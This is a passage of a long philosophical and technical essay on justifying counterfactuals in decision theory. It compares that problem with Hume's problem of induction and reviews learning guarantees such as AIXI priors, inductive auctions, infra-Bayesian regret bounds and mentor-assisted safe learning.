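In Goodman's best-known example, the evidence fits two rival predictions equally well. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. If we expect more of the same, we can predict that emeralds first seen after t will be green, or that they will be grue and therefore blue. People predict green, and Goodman complained that Hume had not explained why.

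The physical and logical hypotheses about Newcomb's boxes are rivals like the hypotheses that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Both fit every payoff the agent receives, but they differ on what the other choice would have paid. Somebody can test the emerald hypotheses by waiting until t, digging up an emerald and looking at it, but no later observation shows what a box would have held if the agent had chosen differently.

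P. F. Strawson tried to dissolve Hume's problem by comparing induction to a legal system. A court can ask whether an act is legal, but it makes no sense to ask whether the law as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to judge it by. Similarly, Strawson argued, proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence is part of what "reasonable" means. Laurence BonJour objects that conforming to our standards does not make a conclusion likely to be true. Strawson's answer helps even less with Newcomb's problem, where two careful groups have different standards. Someone choosing between two countries' legal systems needs some way to compare them other than asking whether each is legal.

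### Schurz's way out

The most ambitious recent attempt to escape Hume's circle builds on an idea of Hans Reichenbach's. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. He compared the inductivist to someone fishing in unknown waters, who may catch nothing but has no chance without casting a net. But some other method might do better, since we cannot rule out in advance a clairvoyant who foresees coin tosses that no inductivist could predict.

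Gerhard Schurz's remedy is to apply induction to prediction methods, which he calls meta-induction. A meta-inductivist records how well every available method has predicted so far and bases its predictions on theirs. If the clairvoyant keeps predicting the tosses correctly, the meta-inductivist learns to rely on the clairvoyant's predictions.

Copying the method with the best record can fail. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* describes "deceivers", methods that start to fail when someone copies them. A stock tip can behave like this when so many people follow it that they create a bubble, and the price then crashes. In one simulation, a cautious version of the copying strategy faced four deceivers, each of which was wrong only when the strategy copied it. The strategy's success rate fell to zero, while the deceivers' averaged three-quarters.

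Schurz's preferred strategy therefore predicts a weighted average of all the methods' predictions. A method's weight depends on how far its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own, and methods that keep doing worse lose almost all their weight. Schurz uses results from machine learning to prove that, with a finite number of methods, this strategy's success rate approaches that of the best method in the long run. It can fall only a limited amount behind in the meantime. The theorem holds for every possible sequence of events, including those with no pattern, so the proof does not assume that the future will resemble the past.

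That justifies meta-induction, but Schurz needs a second step to reach ordinary induction. Ordinary induction has so far predicted much better than its rivals, so a meta-inductivist should favor it now. Schurz considers this argument noncircular because meta-induction has an independent justification. Critics have concentrated on this second step. Tom Sterkenburg argues that the theorem supports following the meta-inductive strategy, which might abandon ordinary induction tomorrow if another method started doing better. Henderson also disputes the step in *Crossing Levels* (2023). Schurz replies in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023) that the step needs a much weaker condition than Henderson supposed, and Bakshi raises two more problems for it in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (2025).

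Even if the critics are right, the theorem still gives people who disagree about how to predict a reason to adopt a common strategy, provided they agree on how well each method has done. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, identifies a difficulty that arises when they disagree about parts of the past. In Newcomb's problem, people can agree about everything that has happened and still disagree about how well each method has done.

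### The loop that Leong relies on

Leong recommends a much less technical answer, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), to anyone who finds circular counterfactuals absurd. Yudkowsky admits that the rules of probability do not solve Hume's problem on their own. Suppose, for example, that the first nine balls drawn from an urn are three red and six white. If you started out thinking that every proportion of red was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you started out thinking that the urn held ten balls of each color, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. Yudkowsky also imagines minds that, like Salmon's counter-inductivist, think an event becomes less likely the more often it happens. When asked why they keep using beliefs that never work, they answer that those beliefs have never worked before.

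Yudkowsky responds by continuing to ask for justifications, using whatever reasoning one currently has. He trusts his brain to some extent because it works fairly well in practice, and because natural selection would have eliminated brains that learned nothing from experience. He knows that this explanation relies on the same brain, but he sees no alternative. His brain would also have to make any decision to trust something else, and no argument could persuade something that doesn't already reason, such as a rock.

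Yudkowsky denies that this makes every circle acceptable. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The statements support each other, but we see no way that writing them down would have made them match helium's actual mass. Yudkowsky can at least describe how evolution might have produced brains that match their surroundings. He adds that he would have to question induction if the future stopped resembling the past, so his circle does not protect induction from criticism.

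### Likenesses between the two circles

Leong is right that nobody can examine counterfactuals from outside all reasoning. In Leong's examples, a physicist starts by imagining a frictionless ball, and a mathematician supposes something that may turn out to be false. Someone who refused to suppose anything could not compare theories of counterfactuals.

Learning from data needs a starting point too. If every possible sequence of future events is equally likely, the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning imply that no learning algorithm does better than guessing on average. Henderson reports a more optimistic response from Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, who argue that mathematicians can still prove that a learning method works well relative to a given set of assumptions. Colin Howson similarly thinks inductive reasoning is justified to the extent that it is sound, given appropriate premises.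 On this view, probability theory is like logic in that it determines what follows from your initial beliefs and your evidence, but doesn't supply the initial beliefs.

This supports Demski's analogy with probability. Critics who reject the proposal merely because it leaves an agent's starting counterfactuals open would have to reject most modern accounts of rational belief too.

Leong also thinks that we have to start with some notion of what is possible, but that we could later replace it with something better. Leong contrasts this view with that of Immanuel Kant, who thought that people know certain truths about space and time independently of experience. Einstein's theory of relativity and the experiments that supported it persuaded physicists to revise ideas that Kant had considered secure.

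In the comments on *$1000 USD prize*, one participant called the circle in counterfactuals an ordinary case of epistemic circularity. *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification* (Sosna 2021) gives the traditional definition, in which an argument is epistemically circular when justification for believing its premises depends on the truth of its conclusion. The commenter connected this with the ancient problem of the criterion. We need a standard to tell which of our beliefs count as knowledge, but we seem to need some knowledge already to choose a good standard. Leong agreed that we can reason only from where we are, but suspected that counterfactuals were a special case because they are so hard to avoid. The concept of a chair, by contrast, does not seem circular in quite the same way.

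The commenter's diagnosis is correct but incomplete. It explains why a justification of counterfactuals eventually has to use some counterfactuals, but not how to choose between two sets of them that both pass their own tests.

### Where the comparison fails

The premise of the inductive argument is a record of past predictions, and nobody needs induction to count how many came true. Inductivists and counter-inductivists can agree on the count and then draw opposite conclusions from it. The corresponding argument for a set of counterfactuals starts from the claim that agents who used other counterfactuals would have done worse, which is itself a counterfactual. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on how much money everybody received but disagree about this premise. The counterfactual argument therefore depends on the disputed rule for its evidence as well as its conclusion, while the inductive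 argument depends on it only for its conclusion.

Trying to apply meta-induction to the repeated Newcomb problem shows the difference. The boxes again hold $1 and either $10 or nothing. Suppose the agent has two advisers, one that always recommends taking one box and one that always recommends taking both. The agent follows the first adviser and finds $10, so that adviser scores 10.

It is unclear how to score the adviser whose advice the agent didn't follow. Weather forecasters can all be scored, because rain on Tuesday counts for or against every forecast, including those nobody used. But an agent choosing between advisers has to decide what the unused advice would have earned.

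- **Holding the contents fixed.** The agent scores both advisers by the money actually in the boxes. The two-box adviser is then ahead by $1 in every round, so the agent comes to follow that adviser. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent earns $1 a round, which is as much as its best adviser scores, since the one-box adviser now scores nothing.
- **Letting the contents change with the choice.** The agent assumes that the prediction would have matched the other choice. The one-box adviser then scores 10 in every round and the two-box adviser scores 1, so the agent takes one box and earns $10 a round.

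Each agent does as well as its best adviser by its own scoring, but one earns ten times as much as the other. Meta-induction would help an agent find the adviser with the best score, but it cannot determine how to score advice the agent did not take. Scoring each adviser by the average payoff in only the rounds when the agent followed it would bring back the dispute about whether those rounds are comparable.

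One might object that induction also leads to conclusions nobody can check directly. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the example of a glacier that once covered much of North America, which no one will ever see. But geologists can test the claim against rival explanations because glaciers leave scratched rocks and stray boulders. A contrived rival could predict the same traces, perhaps by supposing that someone planted them all, but choosing between it and the glacier would rarely affect what anybody should do.

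Most counterfactuals are like the glacier. We cannot go back and touch yesterday's stove, but many people have touched other hot stoves, and nobody seriously doubts that those cases are similar enough. So being unable to observe untaken actions does not by itself make the counterfactual circle worse than the one in induction. It becomes worse when rival counterfactuals fit everything the agent will observe but support different actions, as in Newcomb's problem.

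### Why a bad set of counterfactuals can survive

Leong's claim that an agent using a set of worlds W will approve of agents who use W is another form of Salmon's complaint. Even where the claim holds, this approval is no more impressive than the support counter-induction gives itself.

The two mistakes persist for different reasons. The counter-inductivist gets evidence of failure every day but misinterprets it. The writer who believes that publishing a post would destroy the world may interpret evidence correctly, but never publishes and so never gets evidence against the belief. Publishing a single post would correct the belief, if somebody could persuade the writer to do it, but the counter-inductivist needs a different way of learning.

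The five-and-ten agent is in the same position as the writer because it never tries taking the ten. Yudkowsky's promise to abandon induction if it stops working offers less protection here, since an agent can reject a belief for failing only if it sometimes tests it. Even trying both actions is not enough in Newcomb's problem.

### What makes some circles good

After Leong recommended Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter noted that neither Leong nor Yudkowsky accepted all circular arguments, and Leong agreed. The commenter then argued that if only some circular arguments are good, something must make them good. Yudkowsky does not identify what that is, and the commenter asked how we know that the justification doesn't come entirely from it rather than from the circularity.

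Yudkowsky offers a partial answer. He thinks we can usually tell a good loop from circular logic by common sense, and his contrast between evolved brains and the sheet of paper suggests one test, which is whether there is a plausible account of how the beliefs came to match the world. The example of the alternating digits suggests another, which is whether the argument could have gone against the rule it supports. Induction does well on both. Neither test is sufficient, though, because we need induction to draw any conclusion about tomorrow from a good record.

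Everyday counterfactuals also do well on both tests. People's beliefs about stoves come from a long history of contact with hot things, and somebody who held the opposite belief would soon burn a hand. But given this history, the fact that our counterfactuals also support their own use adds very little. The commenter's suspicion is largely correct in this case.

In Newcomb's problem, the same tests don't separate the rivals, because evolution is a weak guide to perfect predictors and the agent's payoffs fit both hypotheses. If we are left with only each side's approval of its own standard, we are in the position Salmon described.

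Leong's other defense, that a circle is better than no justification at all, also appears in *All knowledge is circularly justified*, which applies it to knowledge in general. One participant in the discussion of the prize disagreed, and thought it good for a theory to stop at unjustified assumptions, provided it identifies them clearly. Some philosophers of induction have also taken this approach. Bertrand Russell proposed five postulates as a basis for inductive reasoning, and Arthur Burks argued that different inductive methods could rest on different sets of postulates. Salmon complained that accepting such postulates makes scientific method "a matter of faith".

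Clearly stated assumptions are at least easier to criticize than a vague circle. For a designer choosing an agent's counterfactuals, though, the result is much the same. The agent uses W whether the designer stops at W or argues in a circle back to it, and a critic can still ask why the designer didn't choose another set.

### How much the comparison can defend

Leong felt much clearer about what counterfactuals were after reaching the circular account, but acknowledged struggling to turn it into a concrete theory or even to explain how it helped. Much of the difficulty was that Leong had almost no idea how to handle circular justification in general, because there were far too many ways to try to make one's beliefs consistent.

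If many procedures lead to consistent beliefs, and some end in one-boxing and others in two-boxing, then a designer can't decide which agent to build just by requiring consistency. Goodman's method has the same limitation, but people who use it to improve their inductive rules can also compare those rules' predictions with what happens.

The comparison with induction does defeat one version of the objection, that a subjective theory fails simply because it cannot justify counterfactuals to someone who uses none. No theory of induction or deduction can meet that standard, and it would be odd to demand it only of counterfactuals. Papineau's modest reply is enough here. People who already use counterfactuals can check whether their judgments fit together, and can revise them when they don't.

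There is a stronger reply for ordinary decisions. A designer who wants an agent to take the ten-dollar bill can point to what happens when agents take ten-dollar bills. This appeal relies on induction and on treating similar cases alike, but the critic relies on both too. The appeal therefore gives the designer a good reason to prefer some counterfactuals to others without already knowing the right answer for the untaken action.

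If two self-approving sets of counterfactuals fit the same observations but recommend different actions, neither reply answers a critic who asks which set to use. Induction is a poor precedent for leaving that question open, because people who disagree about how to predict can usually wait and see who was right.

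## What guarantees of good decisions remain

A designer who cannot justify one set of counterfactuals over another might settle for a theorem that the agent will do well. Demski hoped for theorems of this kind. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the critic who had designed a troll for every system doubted that they would help. The critic argued that any method that starts from subjective beliefs is optimal when judged by those beliefs. If it fails some other test, its supporters can answer that passing would have required acting against their beliefs. They would keep the method either way, so a favorable theorem should not make anyone more confident in it.

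Demski replied that this describes optimality results done badly. Demski agreed that the competing standards for EDT and CDT do not help decide between the two theories, but thought that other guarantees were more valuable. One can roughly rank these guarantees, starting with the weakest, by their value to someone who does not share the agent's beliefs.

1. No other way of acting has a higher expected reward, calculated from the agent's own starting beliefs.
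2. In any world that a program could generate, the agent makes only a limited number of wrong predictions.
3. If a simple rule picks out an action that pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward is at least L in the long run.
4. If a partial description of the world is true, and the best action by that description pays at least V on average, then over T rounds the agent's expected total falls short of T × V by at most a fixed multiple of √T (give or take slowly growing factors).
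5. In every world that a program could generate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the highest that any agent could get there.

### Optimal by its own beliefs

AIXI is an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It gives some probability to every world that a program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, but it satisfies the first guarantee perfectly. Its starting beliefs depend on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another.

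Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of language can ruin the agent's decisions. For any computable policy, however poor, and rewards between 0 and 1, they consider a "hell" world that looks entirely ordinary while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They construct starting beliefs that give this world a weight of 1/2 and AIXI's ordinary beliefs a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that it lives in the hell world.

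1. While the agent follows the policy, the hell world and its ordinary beliefs predict the same observations, so no evidence ever changes the 99 percent.
2. If the agent departs from the policy, it expects 0 with a probability of 99 percent and at most 1 otherwise. Departing is therefore worth less than 0.01.
3. The agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01.

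Suppose the five-dollar bill is worth 0.5, the ten is worth 1, and the agent's policy is to take the five every time. It makes the same choice as the proof-based agent in the original puzzle, but without proving anything. It obeys the laws of probability and Demski's minimal constraint, and by its own beliefs it is acting perfectly.

The problem also affects ways of scoring agents. One standard measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, giving more weight to worlds with shorter programs. Leike and Hutter show that a version of AIXI built on one programming language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. With a suitable language, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They also discuss Pareto optimality, which requires that no other policy do at least as well in every world and better in some. Every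 policy meets this requirement, because for each one, some world rewards what it does and punishes the alternative. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another set of starting beliefs that stops a resource-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

For the first guarantee, then, the critic's complaint is practically a theorem.

### Why prediction is easier

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction uses the same kind of starting beliefs, but it is far less fragile. When it predicts a sequence of zeros and ones that some program generates, its total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the language adds at most a constant to that length, so a bad choice costs a limited number of extra mistakes. (The limit can still be large. If the shortest program is 1,000 digits long, the bound is no help with the first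 1,000 predictions.)

Evidence soon corrects a predictor's bad starting beliefs, but AIXI sees only the results of its own actions. It learns to predict those results accurately, but it may never learn what its other actions would yield. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration, which lets the agent keep its original biases.

Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that adds the missing exploration. Whatever its starting beliefs, the gap between its expected future reward and the best available, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. But it has to take experimental actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a different remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Neither method can provide the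 fifth guarantee, since Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can.

### Paying for promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a setting in which rewards exist only for actions that are taken. In each round, the agent sees some options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and gives an estimate of its reward, called a promise. The agent also has its own estimate. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

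- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate forever, the agent must have tested it. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends. Over these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. It then deducts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward. Every account also receives an allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that each account's allowances add up without limit over time.

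Suppose again that the five pays 0.5 and the ten pays 1. One hypothesis recommends the five but promises 0.9, and another recommends the ten and promises 1. They start with balances of 0.9 and 0.25, and for simplicity each receives 0.1 after every early round.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | five | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | five | 0.5 |
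| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | five | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | five | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | ten | 1 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.00 | ten | 1 |

The hypothesis that favors the five loses 0.4 in the first round and can no longer afford to bid the reward it promises. Allowances build up the other hypothesis's account until that hypothesis wins round 5, where it bids 0.65 and earns 1. From round 6 on, it can bid the full reward it promises and win every round.

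In this auction, a hypothesis makes a claim only about the option it recommends, so no hypothesis can claim that the $10 is worthless. At most, a hypothesis can promise a high reward for taking the $5, and the rewards the agent receives soon show that the promise is false.

The main theorem concerns options with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in each round t, a quick calculation identifies an option and a number L(t) such that taking the option yields a reward of at least L(t). Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L(t).

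1. Consider the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L(t). Its promises never fail.
2. The agent can therefore have no record of failures to hold against it, so the agent's own estimate can be below L(t) only finitely many times.
3. The agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards, so its rewards average at least L(t).

The "if" in this theorem is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. In the original puzzle, this kind of "if" kept the agent from taking the ten. Here it has the opposite effect, because a promise about an option that the agent never takes has never failed. The agent therefore has no grounds for ignoring the promise and must eventually try the option.

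A companion theorem covers payoffs that only look random to the agent. Suppose one option pays the value of a very distant binary digit of π and another pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard Bayesian theory, the only advice available is to calculate the digit. After many such choices, an agent of the new kind learns to value the unpredictable digit at 0.5, so it takes the 0.6.

### What the promises settle

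In the repeated Newcomb problem, with rewards rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, the agent learns to take one box because doing so yields $10 every time. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and predicts $11 loses $10 whenever the agent follows it. Learning this way doesn't require anyone to decide what the other choice would have paid, which was the obstacle for the market in counterfactual contracts and for meta-induction.

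The theorem also implies that the agent crosses Troll Bridge. As long as arithmetic is consistent, every crossing succeeds, and a proof that crossing leads to disaster takes no money out of any account. But the agent's estimates need not respect logic as a logical inductor's prices do, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make them do so. The agent's success therefore doesn't show how a reasoner that trusts proofs should think about the bridge.

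Promises also help with judging which rounds are alike. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives whichever number it picks. A sensible rule always picks the largest. A foolish rule picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent happens to test the sensible rule in rounds where every number is small, and the foolish rule in rounds with large numbers, the foolish rule will have the higher average. Promises correct for this, because the sensible rule can promise exactly the largest number each round and always be right. Judgments about which rounds are alike are still necessary, but they are now part of the hypotheses, so tests can count against them.

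The more usual standard in learning theory is low regret, meaning that the agent earns nearly as much as the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this can reward bad choices. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. One box pays 1/4 + p/2, and both boxes pay p/4 more than that. An agent certain to take one box earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because both boxes would have paid 1. An agent certain to take both has no regret but earns 0.25, so minimizing regret means earning a third as much. The definition of regret already assumes the two-boxer's counterfactuals, as Leong's circle would lead one to expect.

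If a predictor foresees the agent's habits but not its tests, an agent that usually takes both boxes may find nothing when it tries taking only one. The one-box hypothesis then can't safely promise $10, and the theorem about the auction guarantees much less. The results also hold only in the long run, and they cover only the current round's reward, not how a choice affects later rounds.

The conditions can also leave a lot undecided. In the game between identical programs, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, the agent learns to cooperate. Two separate agents of this kind are guaranteed only 1 each. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such pairs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1. One pair might cooperate nearly always while another averages 1.1 each, and both would count as rational. Something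 outside the theory has to choose between them, much as it did under Demski's permissive theory.

### Partial hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, takes another approach in a theory called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent can rely on its beliefs only if one of its hypotheses describes the world completely and correctly. That requirement is unrealistic when the world contains the agent itself, or other agents as complicated as it is. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may itself fall outside it. If so, at least one of them faces an opponent that their hypotheses don't include.

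The remedy is to let hypotheses be incomplete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines a model as a rule that assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The model is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set for the action taken. Within that set, the distribution may be the worst one for the agent, and it may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. The value of the model, V, is the value of its best action. An agent's regret over T rounds is T × V minus its expected total reward.

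Demski suggested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can perfectly predict the agent's decision but not its dice rolls. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Any fixed move may lose every time, but choosing among the three moves with equal chances averages 0.5 against any opponent. A model containing only these facts is true, has a value of 0.5, and does not specify how the opponent thinks. If the opponent is careless and another true model gives rock a worst-case average of 0.7, the agent must eventually average about 0.7, because it has to match the most optimistic of its true models.

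Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on total regret that grow like √T, where T is the number of rounds, in two families of problems. If the bound were 10 × √T, average regret per round could be as high as 0.1 over 10,000 rounds, but only 0.01 over a million. Unlike the theorems about auctions, these bounds limit how long the agent can take to bring its average regret below a given level.

A true model must be right about every action after every possible history, including the actions that the agent doesn't take, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about those. The bound doesn't require settling that disagreement, because it concerns only the rewards that the agent receives. Suppose that the predictor foresees even the agent's random choices. The description "one box pays $10 and both pay $1" then matches every payoff that the agent gets, and the bound holds for any description that does this.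 If the agent's models include this one, its average must approach $10, even if two-boxers are right about what the other choice would have paid. A two-boxer's model, which allows that the opaque box may be empty, has a value of only $1, so an agent that averages $10 easily satisfies the bound for that model too.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm can require an impractical amount of computation. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a program can learn in a reasonable time, with regret that still grows roughly like √T. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting an action to its average outcome. A simpler version of their learner repeats an action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside its estimate of what can happen, it enlarges the estimate. It then picks the action with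 the best worst case. The learner may never discover all the true equations, but it doesn't need the ones it misses because they concern outcomes that nature never produces. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slight extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so fast algorithms for them almost certainly do not exist.

### Traps

These results depend on good feedback and the absence of traps, two conditions that Demski had also expected to need. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, a true model stays true in the next round whatever the agent did in the last one, so its value is always available. Kosoy told Demski it is fairly clear that agents can learn when there are no traps, for instance when time divides into episodes and nothing carries over between them.

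An example shows why a condition like this is unavoidable. An agent has 1,000 days and two buttons. The old button gives a reward of 0.5 a day. The new one either gives 1 a day or breaks the machine, after which neither button gives any reward.

| | New button is good | New button is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Presses it on day 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tries it first on day 501 | 750 | 250 |
| Never presses it | 500 | 500 |
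| Best possible | 1,000 | 500 |

An agent falls 500 short of the best possible total if it presses at once and the button is a trap, or if it never presses and the button is good. Waiting only splits the loss between these two cases, because the old button gives no information about the new one. Whatever day the agent first presses, its shortfalls in the two cases add up to 500, so at least one is 250 or more. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, since the average shortfalls still add up to 500. Over 10,000 days the figures are ten times larger, so the average loss per day never shrinks. The agent can use its own beliefs to estimate how likely a trap is, but then only the first guarantee is left.

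Some theorems remain true even when the agent is ruined. For example, the auction has to test a hypothesis that recommends the new button and promises a payoff of 1. If the test breaks the machine, no option has a guaranteed payoff any more, so the theorem no longer constrains the agent. The agent considers only the current round, which protects it from threats of hell but also means that real dangers cannot deter it. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about the standard that BayesExp meets, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where the best remaining policy is simple.

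### Theorems that allow lasting damage

Recent work relaxes the ban on traps by giving the agent a mentor it can ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either consult its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also found that the agent can become safe and largely independent if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes.

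Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards.

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action for the current situation.
2. The agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor demonstrated that same action.
3. If it finds one that is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

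Over T steps, the number of questions the agent asks and the amount by which its total falls short of the mentor's both grow more slowly than T, so the rate of asking and the average shortfall approach zero. The agent may meet infinitely many situations and cannot start over. The proof assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the agent can recognize an unfamiliar situation.

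The bound on the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, but it can still be large. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and more than 500,000 when n is 10.

In the button example, a mentor who knows about the new button solves the problem with a single answer. But the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, so a mentor who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem sets a low standard. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier theorem, by Kosoy in 2019, in which the agent can do better than its mentor. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. That theorem covers finitely many situations and hypotheses.

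*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain, in a setting where a single action can do unlimited harm. Two impossibility results show that the agent needs caution and that caution has limits. A cautious algorithm still achieves an average regret that shrinks to zero if the situations the agent faces come from a fixed distribution. This guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain a predictor, because a predictor changes its behavior in response to the agent.

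### The assurance a designer gets

The original problem's third demand was a reason to expect good decisions, even in situations the designers did not foresee. The auction and the infra-Bayesian bounds provide such a reason for choices that recur, with clear feedback and no traps. They hold for agents with many different starting beliefs, and nobody has to list the right counterfactuals first. Neither the critic's charge nor the premise that a designer must already know which counterfactuals are good to recognize a good way of selecting them applies here. Even a skeptic about counterfactuals can check the proof that an agent meeting Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions will come to take the ten.

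Outside those conditions, the theorems meet only an easier demand. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know which action is best for a given program in a given world. The theorems concern the agent's long-run average, and an agent could take the five a thousand times and still satisfy every condition on that average. A designer worried about one unrepeated decision, such as whether an agent should rewrite itself before somebody copies it, can apply the theorems only by treating that decision as one of a series. Someone then has to say which other decisions belong in the series, and the agent's hypotheses have to be able to express what those decisions have in common.

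The infra-Bayesian bounds hold even under some surprises, since nature can do anything that a true model allows. But to meet the bound, the agent only has to achieve what its true models guarantee. If the designer supplied no true model that guarantees a high value, the agent can meet the bound and still do badly. The critic warned that optimality results give no protection against mistakes in the choice of hypotheses, and that part of the complaint still holds. Partial models make such mistakes less likely, because a model can be true without being complete.

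Stuart Russell and others define the ideal agent as the best program that a designer could install on a given machine. This definition would apply to single decisions, but such programs are generally hard to design, and the designer may run into the same paradoxes as the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues propose agents that are easier to build, but acknowledge that these have the drawback of "only behaving reasonably in the limit". That tradeoff is good for an agent that will face the same kinds of choices thousands of times and can survive its early mistakes, but poor for one whose first mistake could be fatal, unless someone who already knows where the traps are is there to answer its questions.
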